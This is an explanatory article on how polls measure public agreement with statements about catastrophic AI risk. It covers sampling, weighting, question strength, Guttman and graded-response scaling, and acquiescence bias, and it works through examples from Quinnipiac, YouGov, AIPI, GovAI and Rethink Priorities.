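# Measuring public agreement with statements about catastrophic AI risk: question design and polling error

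## From a survey question to a headline percentage

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI), or people using it, will cause harm on the scale of a global disaster, with human extinction as the extreme case. Since 2023 polling organisations have repeatedly asked the public about it, and journalists and campaigners cite the results as evidence of what people believe. Readers usually see each result as a single percentage. That percentage depends on whom the pollsters chose to interview, which statement they presented, which answers they allowed and which answers they added together. It also depends partly on chance, in who happened to answer the phone or open the email.

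Polls on nearly the same subject produce very different percentages, as the five in the table below show. The polling company YouGov ran the earliest. *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, from the technology site HotHardware, covers a poll that Reuters and the pollster Ipsos ran the same year. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), written for the magazine The Argument, presents a poll of registered voters. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a poll that the news outlet Politico published in September 2026. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

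| Date | Poll | Question type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, from HotHardware | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% say it does |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, from Jain | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |
| September 2026 | Politico, from Common Dreams | Risk that AI could end humanity | 63% see a risk |
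| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's 73% is a convenient example because the university describes its methods in some detail. The figure combines the 38% of Americans who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, according to the release of 30 September 2026. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

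### Whom the poll describes and whom it reached

A poll's population is the whole group it is meant to describe. Quinnipiac chose adults in the United States, whether or not they were registered to vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which came out one day earlier and also touched on AI, covers only registered voters. The choice can shift a result by a few points. In the advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% of all adults and 66% of registered voters said AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years.

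The sample is the set of people who answer. Quinnipiac's consisted of 1,202 adults, interviewed between 24 and 27 September, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews were by telephone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes the procedure, random digit dialling, in which live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, including unlisted ones, and try each at least three times if nobody answers. People cannot volunteer to take part. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains why about a thousand people are enough with a comparison from the pollster George Gallup, that a cook can tell how a whole pot of soup tastes from one spoonful. The comparison holds only if the sample is random.

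Random digit dialling yields a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Quinnipiac describes the chance as equal, which is a slight simplification. Its May 2026 poll included 132 interviews on landlines and 1,184 on mobiles (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). On a landline, the interviewer asks for the adult in the household whose birthday comes next. Once a household is reached, an adult who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while an adult in a household with four adults has a one in four chance. Someone with both a landline and a mobile can be reached on either, which raises their chance of selection. Unequal chances do no harm if the pollster knows and corrects for them. Quinnipiac makes part of that correction by adjusting its sample to federal estimates of how many households have a landline, a mobile or both.

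A probability sample can also be surveyed mostly online. In almost the same few days of September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults from a standing panel called AmeriSpeak. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Panel members mostly answer on the web. For a poll two months earlier, AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists 1,112 web interviews and 53 by telephone. But NORC picks the people it invites at random, so the result is still a probability sample.

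Many other online polls, including YouGov's, use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for payment. Nobody knows what chance a given member of the public had of joining the pool, so the pollster has to adjust the sample to resemble the population. For *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026), YouGov interviewed 1,045 people and kept 1,000, matching them on gender, age, race and education to a model of the electorate it had built from census data and an exit poll.

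### Weighting

No sampling method produces a sample that mirrors the population exactly, so pollsters weight their results. They count some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population on chosen traits. Quinnipiac weights by region, gender, age, education and race, using census figures. In May it also weighted by party identification and the result of the 2024 presidential election. Other pollsters choose other traits. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), for example, weighted the web-panel sample for its *AI Toplines* (2026) by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and by whether respondents had passed attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click through without reading.

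An example with real answers and an invented sample shows the arithmetic. In March 2026 Quinnipiac had asked adults how concerned they were about AI in general, and the tables in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the very and somewhat concerned at 73% of men and 87% of women. Suppose that the interviewers had reached 60 men for every 40 women. Without weights the result would be

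0.60 × 73% + 0.40 × 87% = 78.6%.

Men and women each make up about half of the adult population. So each man gets a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83, and each woman a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. The result becomes

0.50 × 73% + 0.50 × 87% = 80%,

which is the figure that Quinnipiac published. Even with a sample this lopsided, and a gap of 14 points between the sexes, weighting moves the total by less than a point and a half.

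### What respondents judged, and the answers open to them

In the wording of the September release, the statement respondents judged is that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could" and "potentially" both soften the claim. The statement also doesn't specify whether a system would act on its own or a person would use one, for example to build a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked separately which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 73% therefore probably includes many people who worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

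The answer scale is the ordered set of options that the pollster offers. Quinnipiac's had four options, two concerned and two unconcerned, with no neutral option between them. The scale measured concern, not likelihood, so a respondent who thought the danger remote but terrible could honestly answer "very concerned".

The March poll used the same four steps for AI in general, and 80% were concerned, seven points more than in September. The share of "very concerned" was 38% both times, so the whole difference is in "somewhat concerned", which was 42% in March and 35% in September. The stronger statement in the September poll may explain this difference. However, the polls were six months apart, and the September release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so a change in opinion may have hidden some of the effect of the wording or added to it.

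Other pollsters don't use a graded scale. Gallup asked US adults to choose between two descriptions of AI. Forty-nine percent chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use to improve their lives, and another 49% chose the description of AI as very different from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. Someone with mild worries can answer "somewhat concerned" on Quinnipiac's scale but has to pick one of Gallup's two descriptions.

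### From the answers to the headline

The four percentages in the September poll add up to 98. The missing 2% are presumably people who did not know or would not answer. Quinnipiac's March tables have a row for such respondents, also at 2% on the question about general concern, and the pollster counts them when calculating every percentage. Excluding them would raise the 73% to 73/98, or about 74%.

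How undecided people are counted hardly matters when there are so few of them, but it matters a great deal in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, where 61% saw risks to humanity, 22% did not and 17% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure raises the 61% to 73% (61/83). HotHardware instead added the unsure to the worried and reported that 78% either saw a threat or were "not willing to say otherwise". The cleanest practice is to choose a rule and state it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, states that it keeps "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in the denominator.

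The last decision is which answers to add together. Quinnipiac added the two highest options, 38% and 35%, a sum that pollsters call the top-two box. It could also have accurately reported that 38% are very concerned, that 60% are less than very concerned (35 + 14 + 11), or that 49% chose one of the two mild answers in the middle. Quinnipiac's choice is conventional, and the release gives the percentage for each answer in its first sentence, so a careful reader can see which figures were combined.

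Some news reports described Quinnipiac's result in stronger terms than Quinnipiac did. Quinnipiac's own headline said 73% were "concerned" about a "potential threat". The Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal said they were concerned about an existential threat to humanity, and did not separate the very concerned from the somewhat concerned. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed concern to fear, which is a strong word given that nearly half of that 73% said they were *somewhat concerned*. Headlines about Politico's poll also varied in strength. Common Dreams said respondents "fear" the end of humanity, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said only that they "see risk".

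### Three sources of error

Quinnipiac published its result with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, this puts the share of concerned adults between 69.5% and 76.5%. The margin covers only random sampling error, which arises because a different random draw of phone numbers would have reached different people and given a slightly higher or lower result. If Quinnipiac repeated the poll many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value, meaning the percentage that the same question and method would produce without random sampling error. More interviews make the margin smaller, so YouGov's April 2023 poll, with 20,810 respondents, had very little random error.

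A larger sample does not correct for the people missing from it. Some people have no chance of being selected. Quinnipiac's May poll required a phone and covered only the contiguous United States, which leaves out Alaska and Hawaii. Far more people are eligible but do not take part. For AP-NORC's July poll, NORC had recruited 24.9% of the households it approached for its panel, and 29.7% of the panel members it invited completed the survey. Multiplying these gives a response rate of 7.4%. A low response rate biases the result only if the people who answer think differently about AI from those who do not, and weighting corrects for the part of that difference explained by gender, age, education and the other chosen traits. But if, among women of the same age, education and party, the more anxious ones are more likely to agree to an interview, the poll will overstate concern even after weighting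 on those traits.

The margin of error covers neither this problem nor the remaining one, which is what the question measures. Marquette Law School (2026) warns that sampling error is "only one of many potential sources of error", and Quinnipiac University Poll mentions "unmeasured factors" in any poll. In polls about AI and human survival, the question can be by far the largest of the three sources of error, because readers may take the percentage as an answer to something nobody asked. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, asked whether AI would help humanity or threaten it, and 54% said threaten. The September 2026 figure is 19 points higher. Public opinion may well have moved between the two polls, but the later question was also easier to agree with, because people had only to be somewhat concerned about something that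 could potentially happen.

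## How strong the statement is

One statement is stronger than another if it takes more to make it true. "AI could cause human extinction" is stronger than "AI could do harm", because AI could do a great deal of harm without killing everyone. Respondents have more grounds for rejecting a stronger statement, so a pollster who uses one should expect less agreement. The size of the drop depends on which part of the statement the pollster strengthens.

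Take the sentence "AI could cause a catastrophe". The table below strengthens it six times, changing one element each time.

| Element | Rewritten sentence | What a respondent must now also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI could cause human extinction. | The catastrophe could kill everyone |
| Verb | AI will cause a catastrophe. | It is certain, or nearly so |
| Time limit | AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years. | It could happen soon |
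| Agent | AI acting on its own could cause a catastrophe. | It could happen without a person directing it |
| Comparison | AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. | It could match a danger people already know |
| Call for action | AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments should make preventing it a priority. | Governments should do something about it |

Each of the six rewritten sentences implies the original, so a consistent person who accepts any of them also accepts the original. The cleanest way to measure the effect of an element is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. Pollsters seem to have rarely done this for statements about AI risk, and most of the evidence comes from comparing questions that also differ in other ways.

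### The outcome

An early poll by AIPI, which advocates caution in AI development, asked about two outcomes of different severity. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for it between 18 and 21 July 2023. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 76% believed that it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. (The opening line of the same release has 83% for the catastrophe.) The full answers, as transcribed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of American polls that the research group has kept updating, look like this:

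| Question | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely it is that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 28% | 25% | 33% | 7% |
| How concerned the voter is about a threat to the existence of the human race | 24% | 19% | 33% | 18% |

AIPI got both percentages by adding the first three columns. The 86% is a fair description of the answers, as long as the reader knows that "somewhat likely" counts as believing and that three of the four options are counted as a yes. The 76% is not a fair description, because AIPI presented it as the share of voters who believe AI could threaten humanity. Those voters had said only that they were at least somewhat concerned about this, which is a weaker statement and not a judgement of likelihood.

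The two questions also used different scales, which makes their results hard to compare. Voters rated likelihood in one case and concern in the other. Agreement was ten points lower for the threat to existence than for the catastrophe, and the share answering "not at all" rose from 7% to 18%. Both changes are in the direction one would expect for a more severe outcome, but some of the difference could come from the change of scale.

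A 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) allows a cleaner comparison, because all the outcomes were options in a single question. GovAI asked about 2,000 Americans what they expected from high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Of these respondents, 22% expected the result to be "on balance bad" and another 12% "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. So roughly a third expected a bad outcome, and roughly a third of those chose the worst one. At most 12% had extinction itself in mind, and probably fewer.

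More severe outcomes do not always produce more concern. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. They were less concerned about weaponised drones and superintelligence, which the study defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains. They were least concerned, by a wide margin, about AI systems suffering. People asked about concern probably combine how bad something would be with how likely they think it is. Deepfakes are surely less bad than human extinction, but they already exist. Travis M. suggests the same explanation for the low score of AI suffering, which many participants may think impossible.

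Statements also differ in who they say will be harmed. In the same study, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% did so about its effects on their own lives. A statement about "humanity" or "society" therefore tends to get more agreement than one about the respondent.

### The verb and the time limit

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can honestly agree that it "could" happen, but has to deny that it is likely to, let alone that it will. Many polls soften the claim twice. In AI Impacts' record of a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI's effects, once beyond control, "could be so harmful" as to put humanity's future at risk. That statement asserts only that the harm might create a risk, not that humanity would lose its future. AIPI combined "could" with a likelihood scale. Read literally, its question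 was how likely it is that a catastrophe is possible, so a careful voter might have answered "extremely likely" while thinking the catastrophe itself remote. Most people presumably ignored the "could" and rated how likely the catastrophe was.

Polls that ask directly whether extinction is likely get much lower figures, such as 27% in The Argument's 2026 poll. The verb can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, since the polls also differ in year, population and answer scale. A 2021 survey for the Stevens Institute of Technology, an American university, included two similar items in the same questionnaire. Sixty-seven percent were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", and 51% thought it likely that "humans won't be able to control AI". But the first item measured concern and the second measured perceived likelihood, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a prediction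 rather than a possibility.

A longer time limit should produce at least as much agreement that extinction is likely. The next 50 years include the next ten, so nobody can consistently think extinction more likely within ten years than within 50. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50.

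GovAI found no such effect in an experiment on a different subject. It asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly gave respondents no time frame or one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. About a quarter of each group had no opinion. Perhaps people expect the effect on jobs to be much the same at any date, whereas extinction is more likely to happen within a longer period. It may also matter that each respondent saw only one time frame. Someone who reads "within ten years" on its own may pay it little attention, so a pollster who wants respondents to take the time frame seriously might have to show them two.

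### The agent

If a statement doesn't say who or what would cause the catastrophe, people who worry more about human misuse and people who worry more about AI agents can both agree with it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, these groups were 52% and 33% of respondents. AIPI's word "accidentally" ruled out deliberate attacks but not human error, so the description would fit a power company that trusted a faulty AI system to run the grid just as well as a machine that escaped control.

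CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The statement is demanding about the agent, since AI must clearly be the one acting, and "will" is a stronger verb than "could". The outcome is less demanding. Harm could mean anything from a cancelled bank account to a massacre, so the result does not measure how many Americans worry about AI acting alone *and* killing everyone.

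A forced choice can also make the difference between the two agents look larger than it is. The Stevens survey had people rate its worries separately, and 72% were concerned about irresponsible use, against 67% about AI becoming uncontrollable. The gap was only five points. Quinnipiac's question measures which danger worries a person more, and someone who is very worried about misuse and almost as worried about autonomous AI adds nothing to the 33%. (The five years between the surveys may matter as well.)

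### Comparisons and calls for action

In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. Half agreed and 31% disagreed. Taken literally, this is a very strong claim, because it ranks AI above nuclear war, pandemics and every other threat. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war.

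Public concern is very unlikely to have fallen that far during the months when ChatGPT became famous. More likely, many people in 2017 took "greatest existential threat" to mean "very serious threat" and did not consider the alternatives. A comparison makes a statement stronger only if respondents actually compare. When they do, they tend to rank AI low. Rethink Priorities describes AI risk as substantially less of a concern to the public than nuclear weapons or the climate, and AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

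Adding a call for action makes a statement logically stronger, since respondents have more to accept, but in practice it may well raise agreement. In the Quinnipiac University Poll in which 73% were concerned about human survival, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. At least 13% of respondents must therefore have supported the standards without being concerned about survival. Those answers are consistent, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire, and safety standards might protect against many things besides extinction.

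Other calls for action also win wide agreement. In GovAI's preliminary results from early 2023, 91% of the Americans and Europeans surveyed agreed that AI is a technology that requires careful management, and 3% disagreed. Labow reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Neither result measures how many people expect a catastrophe. If a poll statement combines a risk with a call for action, people can agree because they like the action and barely consider the risk.

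### What respondents take "AI" to mean

All six rewrites above have the same subject, but respondents may picture different things when they read it. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), 1,000 American citizens defined AI in their own words and then picked the type of AI that had first come to mind. Only 13% picked text generation tools and 5% image generation tools. Robots and virtual assistants were among the common associations that year, according to AI Impacts. Two years later, the newsletter Second Raven asked 500 adults a similar question for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, and most were thinking of tools like ChatGPT.

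Second Raven had first asked these people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Of those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had considered society at all, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. These figures don't establish the newsletter's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, because nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and people who already dislike AI may be the ones who think of unemployment and surveillance. The interviews do show that people who answered the same question were judging different things.

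GovAI's 2018 survey, which *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) describes in full, tested whether changing the term would change the answers. It asked 2,000 Americans whether such technologies require careful management, randomly assigning each person the term "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". The term made no significant difference. If it had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 15% of the time. However, 82% of respondents agreed with the statement, which left little room for a change of term to show an effect. The result does not establish whether more or fewer people would agree that "robots could cause human extinction" than would agree with the same sentence about AI.

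The same survey contained evidence that terms do change what people picture. GovAI randomly assigned each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it. The answers depended significantly on the term for nine of the applications, including Google Translate and driverless cars, but not for social robots.

Describing a more powerful technology had a clearer effect on opinion. In 2018, 41% of respondents supported developing AI, but only 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence. The risk statement "A machine smarter than all humans could cause human extinction" is logically stronger than "AI could cause human extinction", because it specifies the kind of AI. But respondents may find it easier to believe, since someone who pictures a chatbot will struggle to see how it could kill anyone.

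Some pollsters define AI for respondents. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) begins by telling all respondents that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. This makes their ideas of AI more alike, but it also steers them towards fairly harmless uses. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". According to Pew Research Center (2026), 37% were more concerned than excited that year, and 38% were a year later under the new term. From December 2022 to August 2023, when the term stayed the same, the figure rose by 14 points. The change of term seems to have had very little effect compared with whatever happened in those eight months.

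### The Center for AI Safety statement

The best-known statement on AI risk combines several of the elements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published it in May 2023 with the signatures of prominent AI researchers and company heads. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Between 55% and 70% of respondents agreed with it in three American polls that summer, but it is not clear what they were agreeing with.

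To accept the whole sentence, a person has to accept at least four claims:

- AI poses some risk of extinction.
- People can do something to reduce that risk.
- Reducing it should be a priority for the whole world.
- The risk belongs in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement presupposes that AI poses a risk of extinction and asserts only that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Its negation presupposes the risk too, so someone who thinks the risk is real but small, or impossible to reduce, could say that mitigating it should *not* be a global priority. The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list of priorities.

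The sentence doesn't specify how likely extinction is, when it might happen, or who or what would cause it. Someone who sees a one in a thousand chance that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that ends humanity in the next two centuries can sign it without hesitation. That breadth was useful for collecting signatures, but it is a drawback in a poll. A respondent who accepts three of the claims and rejects the fourth still has to give one answer, and the percentage doesn't show which claim decided it.

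To find out what people were rejecting, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. It sorted the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one. The last column multiplies each share by 31.2% to convert it to a share of the whole sample.

| Theme | Share of those disagreeing | Share of all respondents |
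|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with other risks. Many of these respondents mentioned pandemics or nuclear war, which the statement names, and others mentioned climate change. Younger respondents made this objection much more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), although Rethink Priorities had not predicted the difference and would want a larger sample to confirm it. The research firm Public First found something similar in a separate poll in March 2023. Among people who put the chance of extinction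 from AI below 1%, 53% said something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first, which was the most common reason given.

Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them added that they worried about other harms from it. The 31.2% who disagreed are therefore not the share of the public that dismisses the danger, and neither is the 7.3% in the last column. People who think AI is harmless may have given another reason, or none. Rethink Priorities also did not code the comments of people who agreed, some of whom may have doubted extinction but supported precautions. The comments are also explanations given on request, and people may not know why they answered as they did.

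### Testing whether statements are graded

A pollster who wants to know how strong a statement people will accept can use graded statements, a set on one subject ordered from mild to strong. Respondents may not see the order the same way as the person who wrote the statements. In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described a way to test the order. If the statements form what he called a cumulative scale, anyone who accepts a strong statement also accepts all the milder ones, so the number of statements a person accepts is enough to identify which ones.

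Suppose that 100 people judge four statements:

- A: AI could do harm.
- B: AI could cause a catastrophe.
- C: AI could cause human extinction.
- D: AI will cause human extinction.

Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 patterns, and only five fit a cumulative scale. The invented results below include those five and three that do not fit. A pattern's number of errors is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for it to fit.

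| A | B | C | D | People | Errors per person | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the total number of responses. Here 100 people gave 400 responses with 12 errors, so the coefficient is

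1 − 12/400 = 0.97.

By convention, 0.90 is good enough. The seven people who agreed with the statement about extinction but disagreed with the one about a catastrophe may have clicked carelessly, or they may use "catastrophe" only for events like earthquakes. If many people answered this way, the pollster would have to reword statement B.

The convention is too generous, however, because unrelated answers can meet it. In this example 87 people accept A, 63 accept B, 37 accept C and 12 accept D. If those totals stayed the same but accepting one statement made a person no more likely to accept another, most people would still say yes to A and no to D, and the expected number of errors would be only about 30. The coefficient would then be about 0.93, which is a pass. It is more informative to compare the 12 errors that occurred with the roughly 30 that unrelated answers would produce.

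Falling percentages are not evidence that the statements form a scale. A poll could report 87%, 63%, 37% and 12% agreement with its four statements whether or not the people who agreed with a stronger statement also agreed with the weaker ones. Testing for a scale requires each person's answers to all the statements, so a split-sample experiment that shows each person only one statement cannot do it.

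The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima proposed a more flexible method in 1969, the graded response model. It places each person at a point θ (theta) on a line, which here would run from no belief in AI danger to complete belief. For a statement with an ordered answer scale, the probability that a person chooses option *k* or a higher one is

P(*k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)]).

The threshold *b*ₖ is the point on the line at which a person has an even chance of choosing option *k* or higher. Strong statements have high thresholds. The number *a* measures how sharply the statement separates people above the threshold from people below it. The probability of choosing exactly option *k* is the probability of choosing *k* or higher minus the probability of choosing *k* + 1 or higher.

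For example, a question might offer the answers "not at all concerned", "not so concerned", "somewhat concerned" and "very concerned", with *a* = 2. For a mild statement, the thresholds might be −1 for "not so concerned", 0 for "somewhat concerned" and 1 for "very concerned". A person at θ = 0.5 then has a 73% chance of choosing at least "somewhat concerned", made up of 46% for "somewhat concerned" and 27% for "very concerned". If a stronger statement raises every threshold by 1, the same person with the same beliefs about AI has only a 27% chance of choosing at least "somewhat concerned" and a 5% chance of choosing "very concerned".

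Guttman's method counts a stray answer as an error, while Samejima's gives it a probability. If *a* becomes extremely large, the probabilities jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and her model turns into Guttman's scale. Her model also uses the whole answer scale and estimates how far apart the statements are. A pollster could use it to find out whether people resist the step from catastrophe to extinction more than the step from "could" to "will", which a simple ranking cannot show.

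However, using the model means assuming that a single belief underlies all the answers. The comments on the CAIS statement are a reason to doubt this. Two people with the same view of the danger may respond to the statement differently because one of them cares more about climate change.

No poll on AI risk appears to have published either kind of test for its statements. The study by Travis M. comes closest. People who were more concerned about one of its 16 worries tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind a set of answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation. These results give some support to the idea that people have a general level of concern about AI, although a habit of choosing high options whatever the question would produce a similar pattern. They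 do not test whether the statements form an order of strength, because scams, job losses and drones are different subjects, not milder and stronger versions of one claim. To test that, a pollster would have to ask the same people about several statements of increasing strength and publish the combinations of answers they gave, along with the percentages.

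## Agree-or-disagree answer scales

Once pollsters have chosen a statement, they usually ask people how far they agree or disagree with it. This is convenient because the same answer scale fits every statement, so a questionnaire can include twenty of them and explain the options only once. The alternative is an item-specific question, whose answer options are written for its subject. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference with health. A pollster can ask people how strongly they agree that their health is excellent, or ask them to rate it from excellent to bad.

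### Turning a belief into agreement

Saris and colleagues divide answering an agree-disagree question into four steps. Given the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction", a respondent has to understand the sentence, recognise that it is about a probability, decide what probability they believe in, and translate that into a degree of agreement. Asking respondents directly how likely extinction is would remove the last step.

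Respondents have no agreed rule for converting a probability into an answer on an agree-or-disagree scale. Suppose two people both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, and are asked whether they agree that it is likely. One disagrees because 20% is not "likely". The other answers "somewhat agree" because a 20% chance of everyone dying is frightening and "disagree" would sound complacent. People also use "strongly" in different ways, some to express how far their view is from the statement and others to express how sure they are. Someone who is certain that the chance is 40% might therefore "strongly disagree", despite thinking extinction nearly as likely as not.

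"Disagree" is also ambiguous because people with very different views can choose it. Someone who rejects the statement "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy only slightly more than half of the time. They may also always be happy and think "generally" is too weak. This problem is worst for statements in the middle of a range. People could reject "AI poses a moderate risk to humanity" because they think the risk is negligible or enormous, and the pollster would count both groups as disagreeing. Nobody can reject "AI will certainly cause human extinction" as too weak, but those who disagree with it could still range from people who see no danger to people who put the chance at 90%.

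People could also disagree with the CAIS statement because they think AI deserves less attention than pandemics and nuclear war, or because they think it deserves more. The second reason is probably rare, since many of those who disagreed wrote that other priorities mattered more.

### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. More than a hundred studies have found it, according to Saris and colleagues, who list three explanations with some evidence behind each. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike friction. Some defer to the researchers, assuming that they believe the statements. Others take a shortcut, because people who consider an idea tend to look first for reasons it might be true, and a respondent in a hurry may stop before looking for reasons to doubt it.

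The damage is greatest for statements that few people believe. Suppose that 10% of respondents agree with anything. If 60% of the public really accepts a mild statement, the poll will show

10% + 0.90 × 60% = 64%,

which is four points too high. If only 10% really accept a strong statement, the poll will show

10% + 0.90 × 10% = 19%,

which is almost double the true figure. Agreement then appears to fall by 45 points from the mild statement to the strong one, when it really falls by 50.

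The standard test for acquiescence is to show one random group of respondents a statement and another group its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share who agree that "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" should equal the share who disagree that "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts published such tests on conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts, using respondents in the United States and China. On 52 of their 53 questions, the original wording produced more apparent believers than the reversed one.

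They found the same thing with opinions about what people should do. Eighty percent of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept one. Not every reader sees those two statements as exact opposites, so acquiescence may not explain the whole 28-point gap. But the average gap was no smaller for the pairs whose meanings were clearly opposite.

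The size of the gap depends heavily on who is answering. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed one of the American surveys, which Hill and Roberts had run on the online platform Lucid, and found an average gap of 15 points. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the same platform and 3,036 people on a higher-quality panel, Bovitz–Forthright. The gap was 12 points on Lucid and 5 points on Bovitz. (They counted "not sure" as half an endorsement, so these are not quite differences in the share agreeing.)

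If acquiescence shifts the results for the two wordings equally in opposite directions, each result is wrong by half the gap, which is six or seven percentage points on Lucid and two or three on Bovitz. These figures don't transfer directly to polls about AI, because most of the questions were about half-remembered claims from an election campaign. They suggest that acquiescence is unlikely to make a small minority look like a majority on a good panel, but it could account for much of a result such as 10%.

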